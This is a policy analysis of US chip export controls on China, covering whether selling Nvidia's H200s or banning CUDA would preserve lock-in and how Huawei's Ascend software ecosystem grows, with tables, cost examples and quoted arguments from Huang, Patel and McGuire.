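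Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for selling chips to China in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said half of the world's AI developers are in China. Chinese laboratories publish open models that people in many countries use, and Huang argued that models developed on Nvidia's chips run best on them. If bans push those laboratories to use Huawei's chips, customers in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia may have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware too. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. DeepSeek's V4 came out the same month and ran well on Nvidia's chips from launch day, so Huawei's early access to the model did not put Nvidia's customers at much of a disadvantage.

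Huang also doubted that withholding chips achieves much, because China has abundant electricity and can connect more chips to make up for weaker ones. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips cheaper to run, but it cannot replace the chips that Huawei is unable to build because it lacks enough memory. Huang had a large commercial interest in the question, as he estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

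### The case for withholding

McGuire argues that computing power is the only part of AI in which the United States leads China, so exporting H200s would give up the main American advantage. He considers China equal or ahead in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. In *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he calculated that 3 million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026.

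Patel gave Huang the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had given American firms time to fix them before any wider release. Patel argued that with more chips, a Chinese laboratory might have built such a model first and could run more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand. Huang replied that China already had enough computing power for this. But Patel's argument doesn't depend on a threshold, since every additional chip allows a somewhat larger model or more copies of it.

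Michael Horowitz, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that China could use additional chips within months, while the United States might wait a decade for any benefit from developers' continued use of CUDA. He expects competition for market share to last many years, but thinks military competition could peak sooner, for example over Taiwan.

Opponents of sales also doubt that Huawei is enough of a threat to justify them. The Trump administration approved H200 sales partly because it thought Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 had comparable power. McGuire estimates that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei will have made fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, while Nvidia will have made almost 300,000 comparable ones.

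In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a compromise that would let American companies sell chips slightly better than the best ones China makes in quantity, but would cap China's total computing power at 10 percent of the American total. The limit on chip quality would be hard to apply, because software affects how well a chip performs in practice. By McGuire's figures, Huawei's 910C has 80 percent of the H200's rated processing power but only 60 percent of its actual performance. The H200 is therefore 25 percent better in rated processing power and 67 percent better in actual performance. If regulators used actual performance, better Huawei software would allow Nvidia to sell China better chips.

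The cap could also leave little room for sales. Suppose half of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 11.5 million H100-equivalents, stays in the United States. Ten percent of that is 1.15 million, barely more than the 1.1 million that Chinese chipmakers produce. Including Google's and Amazon's chips in the American total would leave more room.

### How much lock-in depends on current sales

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* criticizes Huang for claiming both that selling Nvidia chips to China would not change its access to computing power and that the sales would decide whether China stayed on CUDA. Both claims can be fully true only if each Nvidia chip replaces an equal amount of computing power from Chinese chips. The table applies this to the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November, assuming that any chips they replace would be Huawei's.

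| Share of the H200s that replace Huawei's chips | Gain for China (H100-equivalents) | Huawei's loss, as a share of its 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | None |
| Half | 300,000 | 34% |
| All | None | 68% |

Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, so at first most H200s sold to China would probably add to its computing power rather than replace Huawei chips. Selling them could still help keep developers on CUDA, because a company with enough H200s has less reason to assign engineers to Huawei's Ascend chips.

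Patel compared Nvidia's chips to Teslas and iPhones, which sold well in China without preventing Chinese rivals from catching up. Huang replied that drivers can easily change car brands, while computing platforms such as x86 and ARM, the instruction sets of most computers and phones, are hard to replace. A determined customer can still switch, as Apple did when it moved its Macs from x86 to ARM in about three years, with a translator for old programs. Anthropic's use of three kinds of AI chip supports Patel's view, but small companies without kernel engineers are closer to the situation Huang describes.

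A company's decision to switch also depends on whether it expects to be able to buy Nvidia chips in future. Suppose moving its code to Ascend costs $30 million, and losing access to Nvidia without an alternative would cost $100 million. Preparing an alternative is worthwhile if the company sees more than a 30 percent chance of losing access. If published kernels cut the cost of moving to $10 million, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Better software makes companies more likely to prepare for a ban, which weakens the threat of one.

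China was looking for an alternative to Nvidia before the United States restricted sales of AI chips. Huawei's CANN software dates from 2018, four years before those controls. By 2020 Huawei was preparing to produce an advanced AI chip at TSMC, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Beijing had already ordered government agencies and many state companies to replace foreign technology within three years. American restrictions then cut Huawei off from TSMC, which benefited Nvidia. Controls on making chips can therefore increase China's dependence on CUDA, while controls on selling Nvidia's chips reduce it.

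Large sales helped Nvidia keep Chinese developers for a time. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024. Chinese customers also bought Huawei's Ascend chips under government pressure, but many of them were underused because few useful models ran on them. According to CSIS, DeepSeek thought at the time that Huawei's chips and software were years from being a workable alternative.

That changed after Washington banned the H20 in April 2025, even though it reversed the ban in July. Beijing tightened restrictions on the H20 after Lutnick's remark about addiction, which it reportedly found insulting, according to TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than expected*. In August, Huawei announced that it would open CANN's source code, a move it had probably planned during or before the ban but did not abandon when the H20 returned. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another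 scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that imposing controls and then relaxing them makes future controls less effective, because China prepares for the next ban and learns that Washington may back down.

The H200 offer was a clearer test because Chinese companies badly wanted the chip. Sacks had hoped it would take sales from Huawei, but four days after the announcement he conceded that the Chinese government had "figured that out," according to TTNews. Beijing was then also considering up to $70 billion in support for domestic chipmakers. Washington approved more buyers during 2026, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August, James reported, but Beijing was still blocking large-scale imports in November.

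These events also count against McGuire's claim in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington offered much better ones, and Beijing still rationed them. Tang and Tran more accurately expected Beijing to allow some imports to relieve shortages while its own industry grew. They cite reports that it approved some purchases only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Under such a rule, selling an H200 increases demand for Chinese chips rather than reducing it.

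Current sales therefore seem to preserve lock-in to CUDA only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy freely and the companies expect to keep buying. Neither condition held in 2026. Huang may be right that more developers would have stayed on CUDA if the H20 ban had not interrupted sales in 2025. That can't be tested, and resuming sales now would not necessarily bring those developers back.

### How forced users improve Huawei's software

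Once companies have to use Ascend, they can make it easier for others to follow:

1. A company's engineers run their models on Ascend, find faults and write missing kernels.
2. They report the faults to Huawei or publish the fixes and kernels.
3. The next company has less work to do, so more companies can afford to use Ascend.
4. Developers test more new models on Ascend, more engineers learn CANN, and AI systems have more code to learn from.
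5. Huawei sells more chips and has more money to spend on software.

This feedback loop resembles CUDA's early growth. Bruegel argues that a protected domestic market can sustain Huawei's software while it is immature. No one yet knows whether the process will then continue without protection.

DeepSeek's work shows how quickly the process can go with a skilled user. In early 2025, CSIS expected that moving all of DeepSeek's work from CUDA to CANN would take several years. It compared the move with Google's switch to its own chips and the JAX framework, which took two to three years to produce significant results. Less than two years later, DeepSeek was serving its models to the public on Ascend chips and publishing the code. Training has moved more slowly, so CSIS may still be right about the company's work as a whole.

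The process can stop at several points. If Huawei can't supply enough chips, fewer developers can use them. A company may keep its fixes to itself or write code that suits only its own model. Outsiders who find a fault in Huawei's closed compiler have to wait for Huawei to fix it. China also has more than half a dozen chipmakers, so some engineers work on software that does nothing for CANN.

How much help users need and what they freely choose would be better evidence of whether the process is working than rising Ascend sales, because Beijing can order companies to buy Ascend chips.

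| Sign that the process is working | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New models run well on Ascend without Huawei's early help | V4 ran on launch day, but Huawei had early access |
| Unusual models need fewer repairs | Yu needed 12 patches in mid-2026, a baseline for later attempts |
| Users publish work that others can build on | DeepSeek has released its libraries and production code |
| Laboratories train on Ascend repeatedly | China Telecom is training a second, larger model |
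| Companies choose Ascend when they can get Nvidia's chips | High unofficial prices and large orders for Nvidia's chips suggest otherwise |

If Chinese developers leave CUDA, the United States also loses a source of useful code, because American companies have benefited from what DeepSeek published for Nvidia's chips. If DeepSeek wrote its best new kernels only for Ascend, Nvidia's customers would have to write their own code to use the same ideas. So far DeepSeek has published tools for both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

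### Which software the United States can control

In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to send the company items covered by American export rules. The rules exclude most published software, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. PyTorch, Triton and vLLM are open source, so Huawei's engineers can legally download and adapt them. Huawei has joined the PyTorch Foundation to improve PyTorch's support for its Ascend chips, according to CSIS.

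The government could try to narrow this exclusion, but it would probably face a legal challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A new rule also could not remove copies that people in China already have.

CUDA is easier to restrict than PyTorch, although both are free of charge. Nvidia's license limits how users may redistribute the CUDA toolkit, so it probably does not count as published. If so, the Commerce Department could require a license to supply it to China. American rules mostly do not cover Huawei's CANN, because Huawei writes it in China. The rules can cover foreign software that contains enough controlled American code, but published American code does not count toward the threshold.

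The department has already restricted another kind of software. In late May 2025, it told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, that they needed licenses to sell to China. It lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease exports of rare earths. The restriction gave Washington something to bargain with, but it lasted only about five weeks because American companies needed those rare earths. Design software is easier to withhold than CUDA because its makers sell it to known customers, who need license keys and regular support, while anyone with an internet connection can copy the CUDA toolkit.

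Washington has also tried to discourage the use of Huawei's hardware. In guidance of May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D risked violating American export rules. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without the necessary license. The rules forbid people to buy, use or service a product they know was made in violation of them. The bureau's first announcement described use "anywhere in the world" as a violation, but the bureau soon softened the wording.

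The guidance has not stopped Chinese companies from using Ascend, and American officials have little power to enforce it in China. The guidance poses a greater risk to a foreign bank or cloud company that depends on American suppliers. It may also slow the spread of CANN because American developers, though they can read the published code, take a legal risk if they build a product on a 910C.

### What a CUDA ban would cost and whom it would reach

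A ban on CUDA would not stop the Nvidia chips already in China from working, because their owners have working copies of the software. The owners would lose new versions, bug fixes and support, which would matter more as models changed. Within weeks of V4's release, for example, a company still using the launch-day version of vLLM would have had about 40 percent less output on Nvidia's B200 than one that had updated. But vLLM is open source, so a CUDA ban would block its updates only if they required a newer version of CUDA.

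Smugglers could evade a software ban more easily than a chip ban, since they could download CUDA in another country and send it to China over the internet. A software ban would mainly affect large companies with foreign business to protect, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, along with universities and small companies that depend on Nvidia's support. Many of these users do no work on frontier AI.

If software were banned, Nvidia would probably lose most of its remaining Chinese business, including the large orders for RTX Pro cards, because few customers would buy chips without current software. It would also make little sense to license H200 exports while banning the software that runs them.

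If it banned Chinese use of CUDA, the United States would also lose most of the leverage it gets from China's dependence on the software. Every Chinese user would have a reason to pay for switching, including small companies that now have none. Threatening a ban could be more useful than imposing one, but an open threat would encourage companies to prepare.

Something similar happened with phones in 2019, when the US added Huawei to the Entity List and Google had to stop supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei kept using the open-source parts of Android and then developed its own system, HarmonyOS. It lost many customers abroad, where people wanted Google's apps, but far fewer in China, where those apps were mostly unavailable anyway. CUDA is widely used in China, so losing it would hurt more at first, but developers would keep the open-source frameworks and could move them to another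 chip.

Washington can control rented chips more effectively than downloaded software. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already measure customers' use and can cut off their access at once. The November 2026 rule requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (Didi Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A customer could still divide its work among many small accounts, which is practical for inference and experiments but less so for a large training run, whose chips have to exchange data constantly.

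### Huawei's chips and software abroad

Sales in 2025 gave little support to Huang's warning that a Chinese stack could spread around the world. That May, Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced that Huawei's chips would power a national AI system running DeepSeek's models. TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that this was DeepSeek's first national deployment outside China. Fortune (2025) reported that her office then retracted the remarks about Huawei, and that Huawei confirmed it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Before the retraction, Sacks had used the announcement to justify repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of American chips to much of the world.

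A Bloomberg report in July 2025, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), describes Huawei's other attempts to sell abroad:

| Country | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No interest |
| Saudi Arabia | Apparently open to buying |
| Thailand | Status of talks unclear |
| Malaysia | Huawei had sought a deal for about 3,000 chips, status unclear |

Three thousand chips would be 0.2 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, so Huawei could supply a few deals of this size, but it would find it much harder to match large American ones. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 GB300 chips the US government planned to let the United Arab Emirates buy in 2025 had half as much processing power as all the chips Huawei made that year, even on assumptions generous to Huawei. In December 2025, he found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated.

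Huawei's cloud business now also offers Ascend 950 clusters for rent to foreign customers, so they can try CANN without buying or maintaining the chips. We can't tell from the offer alone how many have signed up. While chips are in short supply, renting them to foreign customers leaves fewer for Chinese companies, which limits how far Huawei can expand the service.

Selling Nvidia's chips to China could ease that shortage. McGuire warns that Chinese cloud companies could put H200s in their own data centers abroad, or use them at home and export the Chinese chips they no longer need. Those exports would help spread Huawei's technology, even though the H200 sales are meant to keep the world on American technology.

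Open models do less to spread Huawei's hardware than Huang suggests. A company in Malaysia can download V4 and run it on Nvidia's chips, as most of DeepSeek's foreign users probably do. Huawei would gain an advantage only if new Chinese models ran much better on Ascend, or if Nvidia's versions arrived months later. Patel argued that Nvidia has enough skilled engineers to adapt any popular open model. Nvidia's chips are also more advanced than those Huawei can make, so a foreign customer with access to both would choose Huawei for speed only if a model suited Ascend extremely well. Price, delivery times or fear of American restrictions could still lead the customer to choose Huawei.
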